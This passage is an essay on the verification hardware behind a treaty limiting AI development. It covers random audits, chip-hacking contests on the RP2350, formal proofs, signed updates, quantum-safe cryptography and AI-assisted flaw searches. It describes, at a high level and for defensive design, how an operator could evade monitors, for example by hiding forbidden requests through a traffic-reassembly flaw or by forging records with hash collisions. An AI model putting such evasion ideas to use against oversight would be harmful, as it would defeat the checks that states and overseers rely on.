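Investigations would be more routine if their annual number were fixed, like that of the inspections Washington and Moscow discussed in 1963. The verifier would choose which alarms to investigate at random, so an investigation would not imply an accusation. If one of 37 alarms in a year came from cheating, three investigations would have an 8 per cent chance of including it, and seven would have a 19 per cent chance. Both exceed the 5 per cent needed to deter cheating when the penalty is 20 times the gain, provided that investigators can recognise the cause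 of an alarm when they find it.

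## Testing, repairing and updating the system

Some false alarms and some successful attacks will come from flaws that nobody noticed before installation. Engineers can search for these flaws in advance, but so can an attacking state, which can build a copy of the equipment and attack it in private for years. The two states can repair a flaw that a public tester finds, but an intelligence service that finds it first has good reason to keep it secret.

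Cankaya replies that the attacker would need a flaw that open testing had missed. This is reassuring only if open testing finds most of the flaws. Two teams working independently can roughly estimate what share it finds. For example, if the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, 10 of them the same, the second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all flaws, there are about 30 in total. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. If their lists did not overlap, the teams could not estimate how many flaws remained.

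### Open designs and independent copies

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for flaws, but skilled people may not look, and the installed device may not match the published design. Publication also helps an attacker build a better replica, though this matters less than usual for verification equipment because the rival that supplies or hosts a device will probably learn its design anyway.

Aarne and Petrie list three ways for rivals to agree on hardware: examining an existing design, developing a new one together, or using redundant designs from opposing sides. They suggest that different components may need different approaches.

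The repeatable build process needed for attestation also lets both states compile the published code themselves and compare the results. If the programs are identical, neither state tampered with the program during compilation. In a more demanding version, separate teams write their own programs from the same specification. N-Variant Systems, a software design that Cankaya cites, runs different versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker needs a single input that defeats every version.

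Comparing versions built by different teams exposes a mistake that only one team made, but it can miss a mistake in the specification, because every team may copy it. Building several versions is also expensive. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security*, think the cost of diverse, redundant hardware makes it attractive only for systems such as aircraft and military equipment. An AI treaty could probably justify that cost for a few small devices.

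### A contest to break a chip

Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, has tested the security of its RP2350 chip by paying people to break it. The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a simple chip that controls another device, and costs about a dollar. It has several features meant to block unauthorised software and protect stored secrets.

According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret value from the chip within a month. When nobody did, it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Four entries then succeeded, and the company paid all four in full. A separate team commissioned by the company found a fifth flaw.

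If the contest had ended after a month, the company could truthfully have said that nobody had broken the chip. The five successful attacks relied on five different flaws, which suggests that more may remain, although the attackers used different techniques and so were probably looking in different places.

Muench, Cullen and colleagues report in *Security through Transparency* (2025) that their attacks worked despite countermeasures designed to prevent them. The company concluded that it had overestimated its fault detectors and the difficulty of some attacks. One flaw depended on how a compiler had arranged the machine instructions, so reading the source code alone might not have revealed it. All four winning entries required physical access to the chip. That requirement may reassure an ordinary customer more than a verifier, whose equipment would be in the operator's building.

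A prize also attracts only people who are willing to publish. One winner spent several months on his entry, and $20,000 is a fairly modest reward for that much work. RAND assumes that its strongest class of attackers has a budget of a billion dollars, which is 50,000 times as large.

In July 2025, Raspberry Pi offered another $20,000 for a practical way to extract a key from its specially protected encryption software through a side channel. After almost six months without a winner, it switched off one of the software's defences to make the task easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026, according to its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. One reader commented that the prize was too low to attract people with the necessary skills. The lack of a winner could mean that the protection was good or that the best attackers were not interested. Removing a defence was sensible, because if attackers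 still fail, the full version probably has some margin of safety.

The first contest also shows how long repairs can take. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company released a new version of the chip about half a year after announcing the results, fixing four of the five flaws. The fifth was in the memory itself, and for that one the company promised guidance on storing secrets more safely. It withdrew unsold stock of the old version but had already sold more than half a million boards using the RP2350.

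Nobody can rewire the chips already in use. Their owners could guard against two of the flaws by changing settings, but one of these changes also prevented firmware updates over USB. Two other flaws had no remedy on existing chips.

### Proving that a small part works

Testing tries a limited number of inputs, while formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design meets its specification for every input. For example, a circuit might compare two 256-bit hashes and output 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. There are 2⁵¹² possible pairs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take more than 10¹³⁷ years.

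A proof can be short because the circuit treats every bit position the same way. Each position has only four cases: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. An engineer shows that the circuit handles all four correctly, then that it outputs 0 only if every position matches. These two steps cover all 2⁵¹² pairs of hashes. The proof does not show how long the circuit takes. If the circuit stopped at the first difference, every answer would still be right, but its timing would reveal how much of the two hashes matched.

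Proofs become much harder as designs grow. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) describes the formal verification of a small hardware component that relies on no trusted software. According to the paper, the same approach is infeasible for existing enclaves such as Intel's, because a proof would have to model every processor feature that might expose protected data. Any change to the processor's design would also invalidate the proof.

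TrustGuard avoids having to prove that a whole processor works. Zhang and colleagues have the processor send a record of each step to a checking unit called the Sentry, which repeats the calculations. If the record shows 6 × 7 = 43, the Sentry blocks any output that depends on that result. It also checks codes attached to data from memory, so an attacker cannot substitute different data unnoticed.

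The Sentry is simpler than a processor because it does not have to schedule the work or guess which instruction will come next. Its hardware description is 3,543 lines long, compared with 7,270 for a simple processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three more complex ones. The comparison is rough because the designs use different programming languages. In simulations, TrustGuard slowed the processor by about 15 per cent and raised energy use by 41 per cent.

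Zhang and colleagues called the Sentry "amenable to formal verification" but did not verify it. Researchers have since produced a computer-checked proof of how the Sentry and the processor work together, as a first step towards verifying the whole system.

Even a complete proof would not cover several risks that matter between rivals. TrustGuard releases the output of approved software even if that software contains a mistake. It does not stop leaks through timing, energy use or deliberate failures, and it does not guarantee that the system will keep running. It also assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the Sentry, but an operator owns the building that houses it. A proof about a design also does not show that a foundry made the chip correctly.

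Proofs are therefore most useful for small parts that everything else depends on, such as the circuits that compare verdicts and check signatures. Cankaya proposes that each state trust only software that is formally verifiable or made in its own country. Under that rule, most large programs would have to be made domestically, which is another reason for each state to have its own computers in the audit facility.

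### An update, from the repair to the restart

Someone might find that, under certain conditions, the program reassembling network traffic inside the audit facility drops part of a message. An operator could use this flaw to hide forbidden requests from the AI inspectors.

Each state writes the repair for its own system, though some systems may not have the flaw because their software is separate. The operator then inspects the verifier's new code to make sure that it does not also search for something else, such as a particular weapons project. But the verifier may not want to reveal its screening methods, because the operator could practise evading them. Keeping the reassembly program separate from the screening software would let the operator inspect the reassembly program without seeing those methods.

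Inspectors can also run the old and new versions on the same stored records. The results should differ only where the old version dropped something, and any other difference needs an explanation.

Both states then sign the approved version. Cankaya points out that checking for both signatures is simple enough for very small hardware, even when the program is complicated. For FlexHEGs, Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if enough members of an agreed group have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different approvals, so a small repair might need fewer signatures than a new rule about which models may run. An update that changes the approval rules themselves should need the broadest consent, because a single careless approval could give one state control over every later update.

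The device also has to refuse old versions, or an attacker could reinstall a genuine program with a known flaw. Rollback protection does this by storing a minimum version number in secure memory. If the new version turns out to be faulty, engineers have to give the old one a higher number and ask both states to sign it again before they can restore it.

It is harder to confirm that a machine is running the new program. If the program enters the facility through a fibre splitter, both states can check that it matches the signed version. But the splitter does not show what the verifier's machine does with it, and a corrupted machine could report the expected hash while running something else. The verifier can rely on its own controller and on test records with known answers. The operator still has to rely on the facility's isolation and the comparison of verdicts. Erasing the machine and filling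 its memory with random data before loading the new program would leave little room for hidden software.

Cankaya has not settled how to feed code into the facility securely, because one party has to supply the transmitter in front of the splitter.

While the facility is closed, the network taps keep sending hashes and the operator keeps storing the matching data. The states can therefore delay audits for a week without losing evidence, and later repeat any audits the flaw may have affected. Taps are harder to pause, because a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. To update a tap, the states would need a second one to keep recording, or they would have to stop the traffic.

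Requiring both signatures lets an operator delay the repair of a flaw it is exploiting. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEGs could be required to install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, or else block the AI chip. The interval could be adjustable. This would stop owners from keeping old firmware, but a state could then halt chips by withholding its approval, as it could with usage licences.

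An audit facility could follow a milder rule because it does not control the AI chips. If the states missed a repair deadline, the facility could still issue verdicts but mark them as provisional, and the operator would have to keep the affected records for a second check.

### Fixed or programmable?

Cankaya avoids most of these problems for the network taps by making them non-programmable. A tap would run no software, and it would read only the parts of each packet needed to handle it, without interpreting the contents. Nobody could send it a malicious update, but a flaw could be fixed only by replacing the hardware. The company behind the RP2350 needed about half a year to produce a corrected chip. Two rival states would also have to agree on the new part, examine it and install it at every site.

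Cankaya suggests using reconfigurable chips for the taps. Repairing a tap by reconfiguring its chip would be much quicker than ordering a new chip, but the states would have to lock the configuration and allow changes only during a joint visit. An intruder who reached the device might still be able to reconfigure it, so the tap would depend more heavily on physical guarding.

Whether to build a part in fixed hardware or keep it programmable should depend mainly on how often it has to change. Hashing network traffic will probably be much the same task in five years, so it makes sense to build it in fixed hardware, as Cankaya proposes, and keep the screening programmable.

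### Replacing outdated cryptography

Hashing and signing methods may need replacing even if their tasks stay the same. The off-switch circuits that Petrie proposes check licences with ECDSA, a common signature method, and Ansari notes that the public keys are in permanent memory. Someone with a powerful enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from the public key and then forge licences. Engineers could not replace the signature method in chips already made.

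Ansari cites an estimate that built-in metering for AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely. If off-switches took as long, a signature method chosen at the start would have to stay secure for 5.5 to 8 years before the chips were widespread, and then for the chips' working lives.

The main danger with hashes is that an operator finds two sets of data with the same hash, one recording forbidden work and the other harmless. It could then do the forbidden work, hand over the hash and later show the auditors the harmless set. With a sound 256-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A Bitcoin-mining machine that makes 200 trillion attempts a second would need about 5 × 10¹⁶ years. But researchers sometimes discover shortcuts, as they did for MD5 and SHA-1, both once standard hash methods.

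If a hash method begins to look weak, the operator could compute new hashes for its stored data with a stronger method. The audit facility would then check a random sample to confirm that the old and new hashes came from the same data. The states should do this early, because once an operator can find two records with the same hash, it may already have prepared two versions of a record before handing over the hash.

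From the start, a tap could also send two hashes of everything, using unrelated methods. An operator would then need two different data sets with matching hashes under both methods. This would require another hashing circuit and more storage, but it would give the states time to replace a fixed tap if one method failed.

Zero-knowledge proofs may need replacing too. Cankaya cites a survey in which two families of proof systems, zk-STARKs and VOLE-ZK, protect against quantum computers but produce larger proofs. Better encryption protects only future traffic, because a spy who has recorded encrypted messages can keep them until someone breaks the old method.

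### AI and the search for flaws

AI models can help find flaws in software, and Cankaya's threat model assumes that states will use AI in their attacks. AI makes secret testing more worrying because a state can run many searches at once. If each search had a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a certain flaw, 3,000 independent searches would have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Searches by copies of the same model would not be fully independent, since they would tend to miss the same flaws.

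Ansari notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers. One way to test a model's hacking ability is to have it attack a simulated company network. A model that succeeds can combine several steps, such as finding a weak machine, taking over an account and moving on to other machines. This test is relevant to the verifier's headquarters, its suppliers' design offices and the offices that sign updates, because they all use ordinary networks. The attacks on the OPCW and the American telephone companies suggest that a state might attack these places first.

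A simulated network attack is weaker evidence about taps and data diodes. On a network, a model can try something, read the response and try again, but it can learn little from a tap that runs no software and sends out only hashes. An attacker could learn more from a replica in a laboratory, but people would still have to build the replica and connect the instruments. The RP2350 attacks needed such physical work. AI could shorten it by analysing measurements or searching the published circuits for mistakes.

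Simulations may also lack defenders who respond to alarms. A state that fears exposure cares about how often its attack would go unnoticed, so a test that measures only whether a model breaks in may overstate the threat.

Defenders can use the same tools before installation, with full access to the design and help from the people who made it. Each state could use its own models to inspect every update. But if one state's model finds no flaws, the other state has little reason to trust that result. A formal proof is more useful between rivals because each can check it with a small program, regardless of who or what wrote the proof. AI that helps engineers write proofs could be particularly valuable.

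Testing with AI may not benefit the two states equally, because the one with the stronger model could find flaws that its rival's testers cannot. If the agreement restricts powerful models, the states will also have to decide whether testers may use them. If AI finds flaws faster, hardware that takes half a year to repair becomes harder to defend.

### Would rivals tell each other?

If both states use the same design, a flaw that hides forbidden work could help either of them cheat. A state that finds such a flaw and intends to comply should want it repaired before its rival finds it, but a state that wants to keep the option of cheating has a reason to stay silent. The rival cannot easily tell whether a silent state is hiding a flaw, because a state that has found none would also report nothing.

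The available precedents are only partial, because none of them involved a state giving up a flaw that it could have used against a rival. Britain and Norway published the designs of their warhead instruments, but they are allies. Simmons revealed a way to hide information in the signatures of missile sensors, but the flaw would have harmed his own country. The RP2350 contest rewarded strangers for reporting flaws, although Raspberry Pi wrote that most chip makers prefer "not to talk about them".

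Disclosure can also help attackers. The RP2350 flaws were public for about half a year before the corrected chip went on sale. When a reader raised this objection, Eben Upton, the head of Raspberry Pi, agreed and said that the best policy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use. Under a treaty, the rival could use a full report to cheat until the repair was in place.

The states could reduce this risk by reporting in stages to a joint technical group. The first report would identify the affected part, so that inspectors could watch it more closely or switch to a spare. The details would follow once both states had temporary protection. The agreement should also prevent a state that reports a flaw in its own equipment from being automatically accused of planting it. Otherwise, neither state will want to report a flaw first.

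Joint tests on a replica could make reporting flaws more routine. Each state might still hold back its best discovery, but the tests would remove flaws that both teams could find, and a third state would probably find those too.
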